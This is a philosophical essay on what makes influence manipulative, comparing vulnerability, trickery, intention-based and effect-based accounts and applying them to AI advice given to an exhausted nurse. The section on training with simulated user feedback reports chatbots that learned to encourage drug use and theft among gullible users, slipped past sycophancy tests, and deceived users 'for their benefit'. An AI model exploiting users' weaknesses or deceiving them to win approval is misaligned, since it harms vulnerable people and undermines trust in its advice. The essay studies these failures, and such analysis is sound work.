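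Two stories about martinis show why this account emphasizes covertness. In the first, your friends know that you love martinis and shouldn't drink, and they tempt you with the finest ones. In the second, different friends know that you plan to spend the evening drinking and that you worry about your weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober without suspecting a plan. On this account, only the second group manipulated you. You could see what the first group was doing, so you could factor it into your decision or try to resist it. The second group got you to act for reasons that were really theirs, and you would feel played if you found out. Manipulation is distinctive, on this view, because it takes away part of our authorship of our own decisions.

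The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that "hidden" is too hard to define. A government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets surely need not explain the psychology that makes them work. One reply is that no such explanation is necessary, because people rely on reasonable assumptions about why things are there, and smokers can tell roughly what the pictures are for. The influence would have been hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that people would drink instead of smoking.

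The longer article applies this test to Uber. It counts Uber's maps as manipulative because they blurred the difference between current and predicted demand, which misled drivers about where they could earn more. Uber also reminded drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of $330. This plays on people's fondness for round goals, but the article concludes that it wasn't manipulative because drivers could see what the message was for. It would be worrying, the article says, if Uber secretly timed such messages for when drivers' bills were due.

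These verdicts suggest that covertness matters most in the theory. The longer article says that it is, strictly, the only necessary condition for manipulation, which makes the theory more about hidden influence than about weakness. Exploiting a vulnerability is how an influence stays hidden, and close targeting makes the manipulation worse.

### What "exploit" adds to "affect"

An influence exploits a weakness only if the weakness explains why the influence works and the influencer makes use of that weakness. It isn't enough that the weakness affects how the person takes in the influence. The nurse's tiredness affects how she takes in anything she reads at 1 a.m., including a fair list of reasons, so by that standard any advice she read then would be manipulative.

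We can check whether a weakness explains an influence's success by asking what would happen without the weakness. Suppose that pressing people to decide at once succeeds with 60% of exhausted nurses and 20% of rested ones. Exhaustion then explains much of the success, whereas it would explain very little if the figures were 60% and 58%. But a large difference isn't enough to show that the influence exploits the weakness. Advice to go to bed also works better on tired people, but it doesn't exploit their tiredness, because being tired is a good reason to go to bed. The weakness has to contribute to the success by making the person worse at judging or resisting the influence.

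The influencer must also use the weakness, for instance by choosing the words or the moment because of it. If a columnist writes the same column for everyone and its poor argument persuades a tired reader, he hasn't exploited her tiredness.

A case from Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, shows that someone can hide an influence without exploiting a weakness. Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and means to follow it himself. He has noticed that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps his voice flat and hides his enthusiasm. Cohen thinks Michael is acting manipulatively. Michael is certainly hiding something, but he is working around Rachel's compulsion rather than exploiting it, since it would have stopped his advice from working. On an account based on exploitation, he should therefore count as doing nothing wrong, or at most as concealing something.

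In a 2014 essay on coercion, manipulation and exploitation, Allen Wood compares the manipulator to the driver of a car, who steers while the car moves under its own power. His examples of manipulation include encouraging false assumptions and appealing to flaws of character. Wood generally understands exploitation as using someone's vulnerability for one's own ends. He wants to define all three terms by facts about the situation, without making wrongness part of the definitions. This matters for the vulnerability account because, if "exploit" meant "use wrongly", we would have to know that an influence was wrong before we could call it manipulative.

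### Whether the target must lose by it

Manipulation can benefit its target. The friends who posted the articles about calories did the drinker good, by the drinker's own standards. Susser and colleagues accept that a benefit may justify manipulation, but hold that it still harms the target's autonomy. People often suspect manipulators of acting against their targets' interests, usually with reason. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, writing about digital marketing, thought the danger sign was a company having both the power to influence people and interests that diverge from theirs.

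The longer article goes further and says manipulation need not change what the person does. It quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. If the choosing matters as well as the result, someone can interfere with the choosing without changing the result.

The weakness is easier to see in a case from Cohen. Your friend knows that you find final decisions difficult and that you will eventually choose a certain option, which is also the best one for you. He worries that the option will soon be gone, so he hurries and irritates you until you shout that you'll take it. You lose only some composure, but he got his way by making you anxious, and "manipulative" seems a fair word for what he did.

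So manipulation doesn't require the person manipulated to lose anything, though a loss makes it worse. The influencer doesn't have to gain anything either, since your friend gained nothing. If the nurse ought to report, and a model gets her to report by wearing her down, the good outcome may count in the model's favour, but it doesn't settle whether the model manipulated her.

### Exploitation as one feature among several

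Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work, including one based on weakness. In *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, a later chapter of the same book, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which has a set of criteria, none of them necessary. The more criteria a case meets, the closer it is to the typical examples. Exploiting psychological vulnerability is one of his ten criteria. Others include getting into the target's head, lacking transparency, acting for the influencer's own sake, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and influencing someone in a setting where people don't expect it. According to the Encyclopedia, Cohen connects the cases through the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism.

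The cluster view can explain cases that trouble the vulnerability account. Cohen uses one such case against Noggle. A couple are discussing whether to take the family camping when one of them suddenly asks the children who wants to go, and they cheer. The reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. Most people would call this manipulative, but caring about one's children's disappointment is hardly a weakness. On the cluster view, the case can count as manipulation because of other features, such as using the children as tools.

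However, the view gives little guidance in close cases. Cohen thinks manipulation has no sharp boundary and that we recognise it by a kind of perception. That may well be true of the word, but a developer deciding what a model may do needs something more definite. Anne Barnhill makes a more practical suggestion, which the Encyclopedia also reports. She suggests that for many purposes we can pick out the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Exploiting a weakness is a good candidate for such scrutiny even if it doesn't define manipulation.

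### Manipulation in plain view

*(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* argues against what Klenk calls the covertness thesis, the claim that manipulation is always hidden. Klenk borrows one counterexample from Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She can see clearly what he is doing. In a case from Moti Gorin, an employee who wants a promotion tries to make his rival, a recovering alcoholic, relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, all without hiding why. Klenk adds the case of a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

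The longer article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answers that in such cases the influencer has coerced the person if she can't resist, and bad reasons have persuaded her if she can resist but doesn't. Either way, she knew what was going on and the decision was hers.

Rudinow's argument shows that this answer overlooks how a person's weakness can make a mild offer hard to refuse. On a bad day, a recovering alcoholic may be unable to refuse a drink that most colleagues could easily turn down. The rival's offer isn't well described as coercion, since it would be mild for anyone else, or as persuasion, since he was counting on her addiction. She could know this and be no safer. Wood found it more appalling than reassuring that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them.

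Klenk also objects that the covertness thesis makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices it. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer happens to notice, the thesis implies that the buyer wasn't manipulated, though the salesman has done nothing differently. Worse, the thesis seems to make victims partly responsible for preventing manipulation by being more alert. Defenders could reply that manipulation requires only an attempt to hide the influence. Klenk thinks Susser and his co-authors have ruled this out, because they say that a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware. But they also call attempted covertness central, and the longer article recommends judging practices by what the influencer was trying to do, so the reply still seems open to them. It answers the salesman case but not the case of the alcoholic's rival, who never tried to hide anything.

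Vulnerability accounts should keep the requirement that manipulation exploits a weakness and drop the requirement that it be covert. Hiding an influence often makes a weakness easier to exploit, and it may be wrong for other reasons. But if a model told the nurse that it was pressing her because tired people give in more easily, she would still be tired, and the model would still be exploiting that.

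### If everyone has weaknesses

A different worry is that the account classifies too much as manipulation. Everybody has biases, and all advice has to be given in some order and wording. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a surgeon whose patients may be more willing to have an operation if they are told it has a 90% survival rate than if they are told it has a 10% death rate. The surgeon has to use one description or the other, or at least put one first. If any effect on a bias were manipulation, the surgeon couldn't avoid manipulating patients.

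The distinction between affecting and exploiting answers part of this. A surgeon who gives both figures, in whatever order they come to mind, affects the patient's judgment without using the bias, while one who mentions only survival because it will get a signature uses it. The fact that some influence was inevitable doesn't excuse the second surgeon. The Encyclopedia compares the case of a man on a packed subway train, where everyone is going to bump into someone, who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

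A mental shortcut isn't always a weakness. Cohen says that a customer with a short lunch break who takes the salad in front of him is choosing sensibly. Susser and his co-authors distinguish nudges that exploit vulnerabilities from nudges that help correct them, such as nutrition labels.

Some cases remain difficult for the vulnerability account. People who dress up for an interview knowingly use the fact that appearances sway interviewers more than they should, which appears to meet both conditions for exploiting a weakness. It seems innocent mainly because interviewers expect it and can allow for it. To explain that, the vulnerability account has to rely on social convention, which is on Cohen's list.

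### Who decides what is a weakness

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that markets reward sellers who exploit people's weaknesses. Sarah Skwire objected that calling people weak can be a way to dismiss choices one dislikes. Someone who buys an expensive cake may have considered the price and the calories and decided she wanted it. In that case, a critic who says the baker exploited her is overruling her decision while appearing to take her side.

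The danger is at least as great with moral choices. Someone who thinks the nurse should report her friend may call her loyalty a weakness, and someone who thinks she should keep quiet may call her worry about the patients a weakness. Each could then use the vulnerability account to accuse the other of exploiting her, when their disagreement is really about what she should do.

The best protection is to identify weaknesses by how someone decides, not by what she chooses. Exhaustion makes people worse at comparing options and spotting gaps in an argument, whichever side the argument supports. Wood says that manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they considered the matter clearly, which suggests a further check. Once the nurse has had a night's sleep, an adviser can ask her whether she wants to make decisions like this at 1 a.m. after a double shift. If she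 says she does, and that she otherwise never gets round to them, the adviser has less reason to treat the hour as a weakness.

This check works better for temporary vulnerabilities than for lasting ones. Someone who has been anxious all her life may have no calmer state from which to answer. Even so, people who disagree about whether the nurse should report can usually agree that she is exhausted. This gives the vulnerability account an advantage on contested moral questions, because the trickery account needs some view of what the correct belief or feeling would be.

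### Pressing the nurse with nothing but the truth

In reply 3, the model presses the nurse to decide tonight. The obvious way is to suggest falsely that the matter can't wait, which can count as manipulation on both accounts. But the model could also press her using only true statements.

Suppose the model tells her that the reporting form is online and takes ten minutes, that she has been going over the question for an hour, and that once she sends the form she can stop deciding and sleep. It also tells her that she is free to wait, because no patient will be at greater risk by morning. Then it asks whether she would like to send the form now, and when she hesitates, it keeps asking until she does. Assume for now that the model can act for a reason, and that it kept asking because her messages showed she was too tired to hold out.

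On the trickery account, manipulation requires a mistake. Her beliefs are true, the model hasn't hidden the option of waiting, and wanting the question to be over is a reasonable feeling at that hour. If she sends the form while still thinking she ought to sleep on it, she makes the kind of mistake that Noggle's Mistake Account requires. But if she judges, correctly, that she has good grounds to report and that a night's sleep is worth having, she seems to make no mistake.

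On the vulnerability account, the model has still manipulated her if the repeated question worked because she was exhausted.

| Version of reply 3 | Trickery account | Vulnerability account |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a deadline | Manipulative | Manipulative if it relies on her being too tired to check |
| Every statement is true, but the model deliberately leaves out that she can wait | Manipulative, because she overlooks a relevant fact | Manipulative if it relies on her being too tired to notice |
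| Every statement is true, and she acts against her own judgment | Manipulative on the Mistake Account | Manipulative if tiredness is why she gives in and the model relies on it |
| Every statement is true, and she makes no mistake | Not manipulative | Manipulative if tiredness is why she gives in and the model relies on it |

A defender of the trickery account might ask what the user has to complain about in the last case, since she did something reasonable for reasons she accepts. One answer is that the pressure would have worked just as well if the reasons had been bad. If the model had pressed her to delete her notes and say nothing, she would have given in out of the same tiredness, so she was lucky that it pressed her to do something reasonable. She could be glad the next morning that she reported her friend and still object to how the model got her to do it.

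The accounts also differ over deception that exploits no obvious weakness. Suppose a model lies to a rested, confident nurse about what the record shows, and she believes it because she has no reason not to. The trickery account easily explains what has gone wrong. The vulnerability account must either add a separate clause for deception, as Rudinow's definition does, or count the lack of perfect information as a vulnerability, as Susser and his co-authors do. On that view, everyone who asks for advice is vulnerable simply because she doesn't already know the answer.

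## Whether a model can manipulate without intending to

The verdicts on reply 3 assumed that the model could act for a reason. The definitions from Noggle, Rudinow, and Susser and his co-authors all need a similar assumption, because they require a manipulator to attempt or intend something. If a language model has no intentions, then however hard it presses the nurse, it can't manipulate her in any of these senses.

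Philosophers disagree about whether today's models have beliefs and intentions. Tarsney (2024) points out in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that settling this wouldn't help much in practice, because it would still be very hard to tell which intention lay behind a particular reply. We rely on long experience of human minds to judge other people's intentions, and we have no such experience with models.

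### People who manipulate without a plan

Even people may manipulate without planning to. Marcia Baron's 2014 essay on the *mens rea* of manipulation borrows the criminal law term for the state of mind that makes an act a crime. The law doesn't always require an intent to harm, and recklessness is sometimes enough. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) summarizes Baron's view as being that a manipulator must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how, but need not be aware of any intention to manipulate. Also in 2014, Kate Manne argued in an essay on what she called non-Machiavellian manipulation that people's motives can be hidden from themselves.

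Suppose a mother sighs when her son says he can't visit on Sunday, but not when he agrees to come. After sighing, she tells him not to worry about her, and he usually visits because he feels guilty. She has never thought of this as a tactic and would be hurt if he called it one. If manipulation required a conscious plan, she would not be manipulating him, even though he is under the same pressure as if she had planned it. Klenk cites Baron and Manne in describing people who sulk, charm and press others because they are consumed by a need to get what they want, without aiming to make anybody violate a norm.

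The manipulators in these arguments have no conscious plan, but they still want something. The mother wants her son's company, and Baron's manipulator has an aim and could have taken more care in pursuing it. So the arguments show that a model wouldn't need a conscious scheme to manipulate, but not that it could do so without anything like an aim.

### What to say about the model

One response is to deny that models manipulate. Graff argues this way about the algorithms that select social media posts and advertisements. Because we often can't identify a manipulative intention or attitude behind them, Graff thinks "manipulation" is the wrong label for much of what they do, and offers a different account of the problem. This denial needn't excuse anyone, but it does mean that a rule against manipulation would protect the nurse from a colleague who wore her down and not from a model that did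 so in the same words.

We could instead use the word "manipulate" loosely. According to Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Sven Nyholm suggested in 2022 that we might speak as if generative AI manipulates. Carroll and colleagues make such talk more precise by separating incentives from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. A system may never act on an incentive, perhaps because it had too little training to discover that the behaviour increases its reward.

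One sign of intent is that a system changes what it does when the effects of its actions change. Suppose testers made repeated questions stop producing decisions, and the model switched to inventing deadlines, which did produce them. Its earlier questions would then look much more like part of a plan. Tarsney objects that as-if definitions still face most of the difficulties of attributing intentions. A system's behaviour as a whole might fit no coherent set of aims and still push people consistently in one direction.

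A third response blames the people who built the system. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short account of the paper "Manipulative Machines" by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, tests this on an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views videos calling for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are horrified, but both keep watching. The engineer did not expect this, so it is hard to say that the engineer manipulated anyone.

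The company may still be to blame. If a dog bites a visitor, its owner may have to pay even though the owner didn't do the biting. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that talking about a system's intent does not absolve its designers, who remain responsible for safety even when the system behaves unpredictably. We can therefore hold designers responsible for a harm without settling whether it was manipulation.

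Pepp and colleagues prefer to drop the requirement of intention, but doing only that would count too much as manipulation. In their example, Daniel has been sober for three months when he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. So they add the condition that the tendency to influence people in ways that bypass rational decision-making must help explain why the behaviour exists. The algorithm meets this condition, since it shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose. The stranger's case doesn't, since the effect on Daniel does nothing to explain why the stranger looks that way.

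This condition deals with Daniel's case, but it may count too much as manipulation. Babies cry partly because crying gets adults to act before they have thought about it, and few people would call that manipulation. Like the older bypassing view, the condition may also have trouble with guilt trips that people see through.

Another proposal, which Kenton and colleagues made in 2021, casts a deliberately wide net. As Tarsney reports it, an AI agent's communication is manipulative if it provokes a human response that benefits the agent and has any of three causes:

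- the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person was under pressure, because the agent would impose a cost for refusal.

Kenton and colleagues reasoned that a wide definition is safer, and accepted that theirs might be too wide. It could include a story that plays on the reader's emotions. Tarsney adds that an adviser could "bypass deliberation" merely by being so trustworthy that people take its word. Klenk sees the main drawback as the definition's failure to say what the three causes have in common, and a remedy for one may not work for another. A notice that a message is meant to influence you might help against hidden influence, but it won't make a guilt trip easier to bear.

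The definition could be too narrow. A model may have learned guilt-tripping by imitating human writing, and later training may not reward it if the nurse gives in. Without that reward, the guilt trip would seem to count as an error rather than manipulation, though the nurse would feel just as guilty. Carroll and colleagues note that when a model imitates manipulative text, we have to examine the training data as well as the objective.

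### Klenk's indifference account

In Klenk's own account, manipulation depends on why the influencer used these means and not others. The influence must have a goal, which excludes accidents like Daniel's, and an aim to reveal reasons to the target must not explain the choice of means. A fraudster who has a model write to a parent in the voice of a distressed child meets both conditions, because he wants money and would use any other wording that worked equally well.

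In Klenk's sense, a method reveals reasons to someone if it makes her more likely to do what those reasons support because she recognizes them. A picture or a show of emotion can do this as well as an argument can. Asking the nurse to imagine her patients passes the test if the purpose was to help her see what is at stake for them. The influencer need not care about the target's goals. Someone who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating passers-by, even if he doesn't care what they want from life.

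The account can apply to things without minds because Klenk allows us to understand goals and means by their functions. If a video service offers a "watch next" button to keep people watching, the button's function isn't to reveal reasons, so it is manipulative even if it intends nothing. This reading also covers a website owner who turns on automated A/B testing, which shows visitors different designs and keeps whichever sells more. The winning design may contain a trick the owner never thought of, but Klenk holds that the owner may still be acting manipulatively, through indifference to how it produces sales.

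The danger is that everything a model writes will count as manipulation, which Klenk concedes would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. Training on human preferences favours whatever people approve of, so one could say that every reply has the function of winning approval, including the fair list of reasons in reply 1.

We can avoid this result by asking why people approved. If raters preferred balanced lists because the lists helped them see the considerations, then revealing reasons is part of why training kept such lists, much as pumping blood is part of why evolution kept hearts. If they preferred praise because it was pleasant, revealing reasons doesn't explain why training kept the praise. This seems the best way to apply the account to a model. Its drawback is that a rater's click shows which reply she preferred but not why.

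In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk had stated the account as two conditionals, and an influencer who fails either of them is a manipulator:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen another.
2. The method the influencer chooses would reveal reasons to the target.

The second seems too demanding. An adviser who honestly tries to explain something but does it badly has revealed no reasons, yet he is not a manipulator. The 2024 version avoids this problem because it depends only on what explains the choice.

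Klenk also suggests a test, loosely based on the first conditional, that compares what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Testers could give the same model the nurse's messages and instruct it to lay out the considerations as clearly as possible. If the new reply left out the remark that a good person would not hesitate, that would be some evidence that the remark had served another purpose. The evidence would be weak, since the instruction could also change the reply's length and tone.

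The account still gives doubtful verdicts in some borderline cases. Suppose a model begins with a kind word because kind words calm people who are upset. It has a goal, and it didn't choose the kind word to reveal reasons, so it seems to have manipulated the nurse. Klenk, who already allows that lovers and parents often manipulate without doing wrong, can say that this was harmless. But a developer would then need another test to distinguish the kind word from the guilt trip, and a natural candidate is whether the words exploit a weakness.

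The account could also miss a zealot who gives the nurse only sound reasons, but all on one side, and who does so at 1 a.m. because she is too tired to think of reasons on the other side. Since each sentence reveals a reason, the account counts this as manipulation only if the means include the selection of reasons and the timing.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney defines manipulation by its effects, without reference to the influencer. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A deceptive statement does the same to her beliefs. He proposes this as a stricter standard for AI than we apply to one another. People are roughly equal in persuasiveness, which limits the harm that mild deception can do, whereas an AI system can write to millions of people individually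 and may become more persuasive than any of them.

Semi-ideal conditions include only two things:

- The person has seen all the available information relevant to the choice. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet.
- She has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is.

The conditions do not guarantee that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions from what she has read. Her time is finite, and she gets only information that humanity already has. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could roughly create them and find out what people then endorse, without having to decide what is rational or good. He worries that a standard based on the objective good would invite paternalism. Such a standard might permit a model to conceal evidence about vaccine side effects so that people come to the justified belief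 that vaccines are generally safe.

The better-informed version of a person judges what would be appropriate in the real person's circumstances, not in her own. For example, the informed nurse does not need to look up her hospital's reporting policy, but she could well think that the real nurse should look it up before acting.

For beliefs, the comparison can be exact. Let *p* be the probability she gives a claim now, *q* the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and *p*′ the probability she gives it after reading the statement. The statement is deceptive if it tends to make

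|*p*′ − *q*| > |*p* − *q*|.

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.7, a statement that takes her to 0.95 misleads her, although it moves her in the right direction. Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney uses the way she would rank her options under semi-ideal conditions. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her switch from the option she would otherwise have taken to one that is lower in that ranking.

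These conditions are harder to specify for moral questions. The nurse most needs to know what her friend changed in the record and whether it put anyone at risk. Those facts are in hospital files and not available to humanity, so a semi-ideal nurse might have read everything published about whistleblowing and still not know them. We could fix this by including whatever she could find out by asking around. It is less clear how to decide which facts are relevant. The fact that the friend was caring for a sick child matters if mercy should count in such cases but may not otherwise, so whoever assembles the information has to take a moral position or include almost everything.

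Adequate time is also hard to define. With a factual question, we can stop when further reading no longer changes people's answers, but some people revise their views about loyalty for decades. And if the nurse would endorse reporting after reading the arguments in one order but a private warning after reading them in another, there may be no single choice she would endorse.

The idea is still useful despite these difficulties. A developer could show people the main arguments on both sides, let them sleep, and ask the next day whether they stand by what they decided. This test only roughly approximates the conditions, but it would detect a model whose users regularly regretted following its advice, and the developer wouldn't need to know the right answer.

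As an account of manipulation, though, the definition is too broad. If a model honestly relies on an out-of-date policy and the nurse misses a deadline as a result, the definition counts the model's statement as manipulative. Kenton and colleagues required a benefit to the system partly to exclude errors. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger makes a similar objection to the half of Tarsney's theory that concerns deception, arguing that purely behavioural definitions include simple, less dangerous cases along with the strategic ones that cause most concern.

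The definition is also too narrow. If the nurse would endorse reporting her friend, then guilt-tripping her into it or wearing her down with true statements isn't manipulation under this definition, because both move her towards what she would endorse. Tarsney rejected objective standards because they would let a model manipulate people for their own good, but his own standard lets a model manipulate them towards what they would choose on reflection. His definition of deception rules out some of this, such as exaggerating the danger to patients, but not pressure or misplaced guilt. The definition of manipulation works better as a test for bad effects, alongside a separate test of the means.

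### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to exploit people without being told to. They simulated a service that trains its chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user both tells the model about herself and rates its reply, so the model can learn what pleases people like her. Training on paid raters' choices is different because the model usually has no information about the raters.

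In the main setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist. The experiment went as follows:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 76,800 openings in which a user described a problem, such as being tempted by drugs, and wanted to go ahead.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, replied once to each user.
3. The original Llama model also played the users and rated the replies.
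4. The researchers trained the chatbot towards replies with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.
5. They repeated the process with the newly trained chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence. The researchers then made most users independent people who rewarded sound advice. The rest, whom they called gameable, had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while advising the others properly. It gave opposite advice to two openings that were almost identical except for the user's character. The result also held when the openings did not say that the gameable users were gullible.

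A simplified calculation shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice and the other 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, while one that tells the two groups apart and gives each the reply it approves of gets 100%. The gain is only two points, but the ratings include no penalty for taking it.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Harmful behaviour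 also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

On the vulnerability account, the chatbot's behaviour counts as exploiting a weakness if we judge exploitation by function. The chatbot replied differently to users who showed signs of the weakness, and training kept the difference because it won those users' approval. The researchers deliberately made the simulated users reward encouragement, but they never told the chatbot to look for gullible people. A company could create the same incentive without knowing it if a few of its customers gave encouraging replies higher ratings.

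Another setting is a clearer case of manipulation than the therapy one. In the therapy setting, users already wanted to do something harmful, and the chatbot was rewarded for pleasing them, whether or not it changed what they did. In the other setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Its reward therefore depended on changing users' choices. But the researchers had arranged for harmful choices to turn out pleasantly, which they admit is unrealistic.

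They also let a chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, and was quite often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Taken at face value, this resembles Manne's idea of people whose motives are hidden from themselves. But a model's written reasoning is weak evidence for or against intention, because it may not reflect what produces the model's replies.

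Simulated users approve because their instructions make them approve. They can't show how many real people would reward harmful encouragement, how clearly those people's messages would identify them, or whether the chatbot would have changed their minds. Williams and colleagues answer that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback of this kind. That is a good argument that the problem could arise, but it doesn't establish how often it would. They also cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which used real people as raters. It found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

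Shapira and colleagues' proof about training on approval and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding about user profiles, both from 2026, support parts of the mechanism. Neither result is specifically about people who are easy to influence.

A developer who trains on users' ratings can now foresee this kind of targeting. Seeking high ratings without checking how the model gets them looks much like recklessness in Baron's sense, and that is a fault in the developer whether or not the model itself can manipulate anyone.

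## What separates exploiting a weakness from engaging a capacity

One reply from a model appeals to the nurse's compassion by asking her to imagine the patients at risk, and a second appeals to her conscience by telling her that a good person would not hesitate. Neither trait is a defect, and she would be a worse nurse without them. So if only the second reply exploits a weakness, the reason can't be that it works on a weak part of her mind while the first works on a strong part.

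### The case for shortcuts and feelings

Philosophers have mostly argued about this distinction in connection with nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, quoted in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, define a nudge as any aspect of how options are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is an example. Many nudges work through heuristics, mental shortcuts that often give good answers with little effort. Critics object that these nudges bypass people's reasoning. Thaler and Sunstein think people don't always reason much to begin with, since they tend to be "somewhat mindless, passive decision makers".

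Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, thinks this underrates people. He considers a shortcut rational if it suits the environment in which someone uses it. For example, investors can divide their money equally among the available options. In six of the seven investment situations tested, this rule did better than a Nobel Prize-winning method of calculating the best portfolio. Simple rules can beat calculation when nobody can list all the outcomes and their probabilities, and moral advice usually concerns situations of that kind.

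Gigerenzer also defends people who respond to framing, meaning that they choose differently when the same facts are described in different words. In one experiment, participants poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one, and the experimenter then asked them to move the "half-empty" glass. Most moved the glass that had started full. "Half-empty" and "half-full" are logically equivalent, but participants could infer from the wording which glass the experimenter meant. Patients can learn from a doctor's wording in the same way. In other experiments, 80 to 94% of participants chose to describe an operation by its survival rate when it improved patients' chances of survival. It is therefore reasonable for a patient to hear "90% survive" as a mild recommendation.

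This defends the listener better than the speaker. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a Dr Rasmussin who has decided not to give a 90-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, an expensive treatment she wants, because he thinks she won't live long enough to benefit and other patients need it more. To spare her feelings, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, and she "refuses" it. If Gigerenzer is right, Ms Jackson was sensible to hear a warning in his wording. But she would have thought he was warning her that the treatment was too dangerous, which was not why he opposed it. The more reasonable it is for patients to read doctors' words this way, the more a doctor can use wording to steer them.

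The philosopher Neil Levy extends the defence to feelings and trust. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), he counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Emotions qualify because they narrow down options that would otherwise be far too many to consider. Attention to who is speaking also qualifies. When Republicans corrected myths about Barack Obama's health care reform, the corrections worked on both liberals and conservatives. Someone who picks a Republican messenger for this effect is still relying on a cue that deserves weight, because people seldom speak against their own side without good evidence.

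In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy argues that well-designed nudges in general give people reasons. In one study he discusses, 54% of lung specialists said they would order a scan for a patient. When the researchers told other specialists that a doctor had already ordered the scan, only 29% cancelled it. A colleague's decision is some evidence that the scan is worth doing, so keeping the order can be a response to a reason, even if it looks like inertia. Levy even thinks it is reasonable to rely more on such cues when tired, much as people rely on experts in subjects they don't know.

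Not every shortcut fits this pattern so well. People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and examples often come to mind because they were dramatic. Levy can reply that in such cases the nudge gives a bad reason, as a bad argument does. He also doesn't count a mechanism as part of reasoning if it evolved to produce mostly false alarms because missing a real danger was so harmful. His argument shows that we can't condemn an influence merely because it appeals to heuristics or feelings, though it doesn't show that such appeals are always respectful.

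### Benign manipulation and unavoidable framing

A bolder defence is that manipulation itself is often harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulated people still make their own choices and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves manipulation and may even require it. Cohen goes further, saying that manipulation is "not even typically bad". He thinks it seems bad because people have the most extreme cases in mind. He also counts ordinary kindnesses as manipulation, such as quieting someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes more smoothly.

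Defenders of autonomy can answer Buss that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their chosen ends, even if the choice remains theirs. They can also say that the manipulation people would welcome in courtship isn't the wrongful sort. Patricia Greenspan's view seems more useful for advice. She thinks that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. People who are flirting expect some staging from each other, whereas the nurse has asked for help with a judgment and doesn't expect her adviser to work against it. Still, Buss and Cohen give us good reason not to assume that manipulation is always wrong. A kind word that calms the nurse may be manipulation in Cohen's sense, but she has no reason to mind it.

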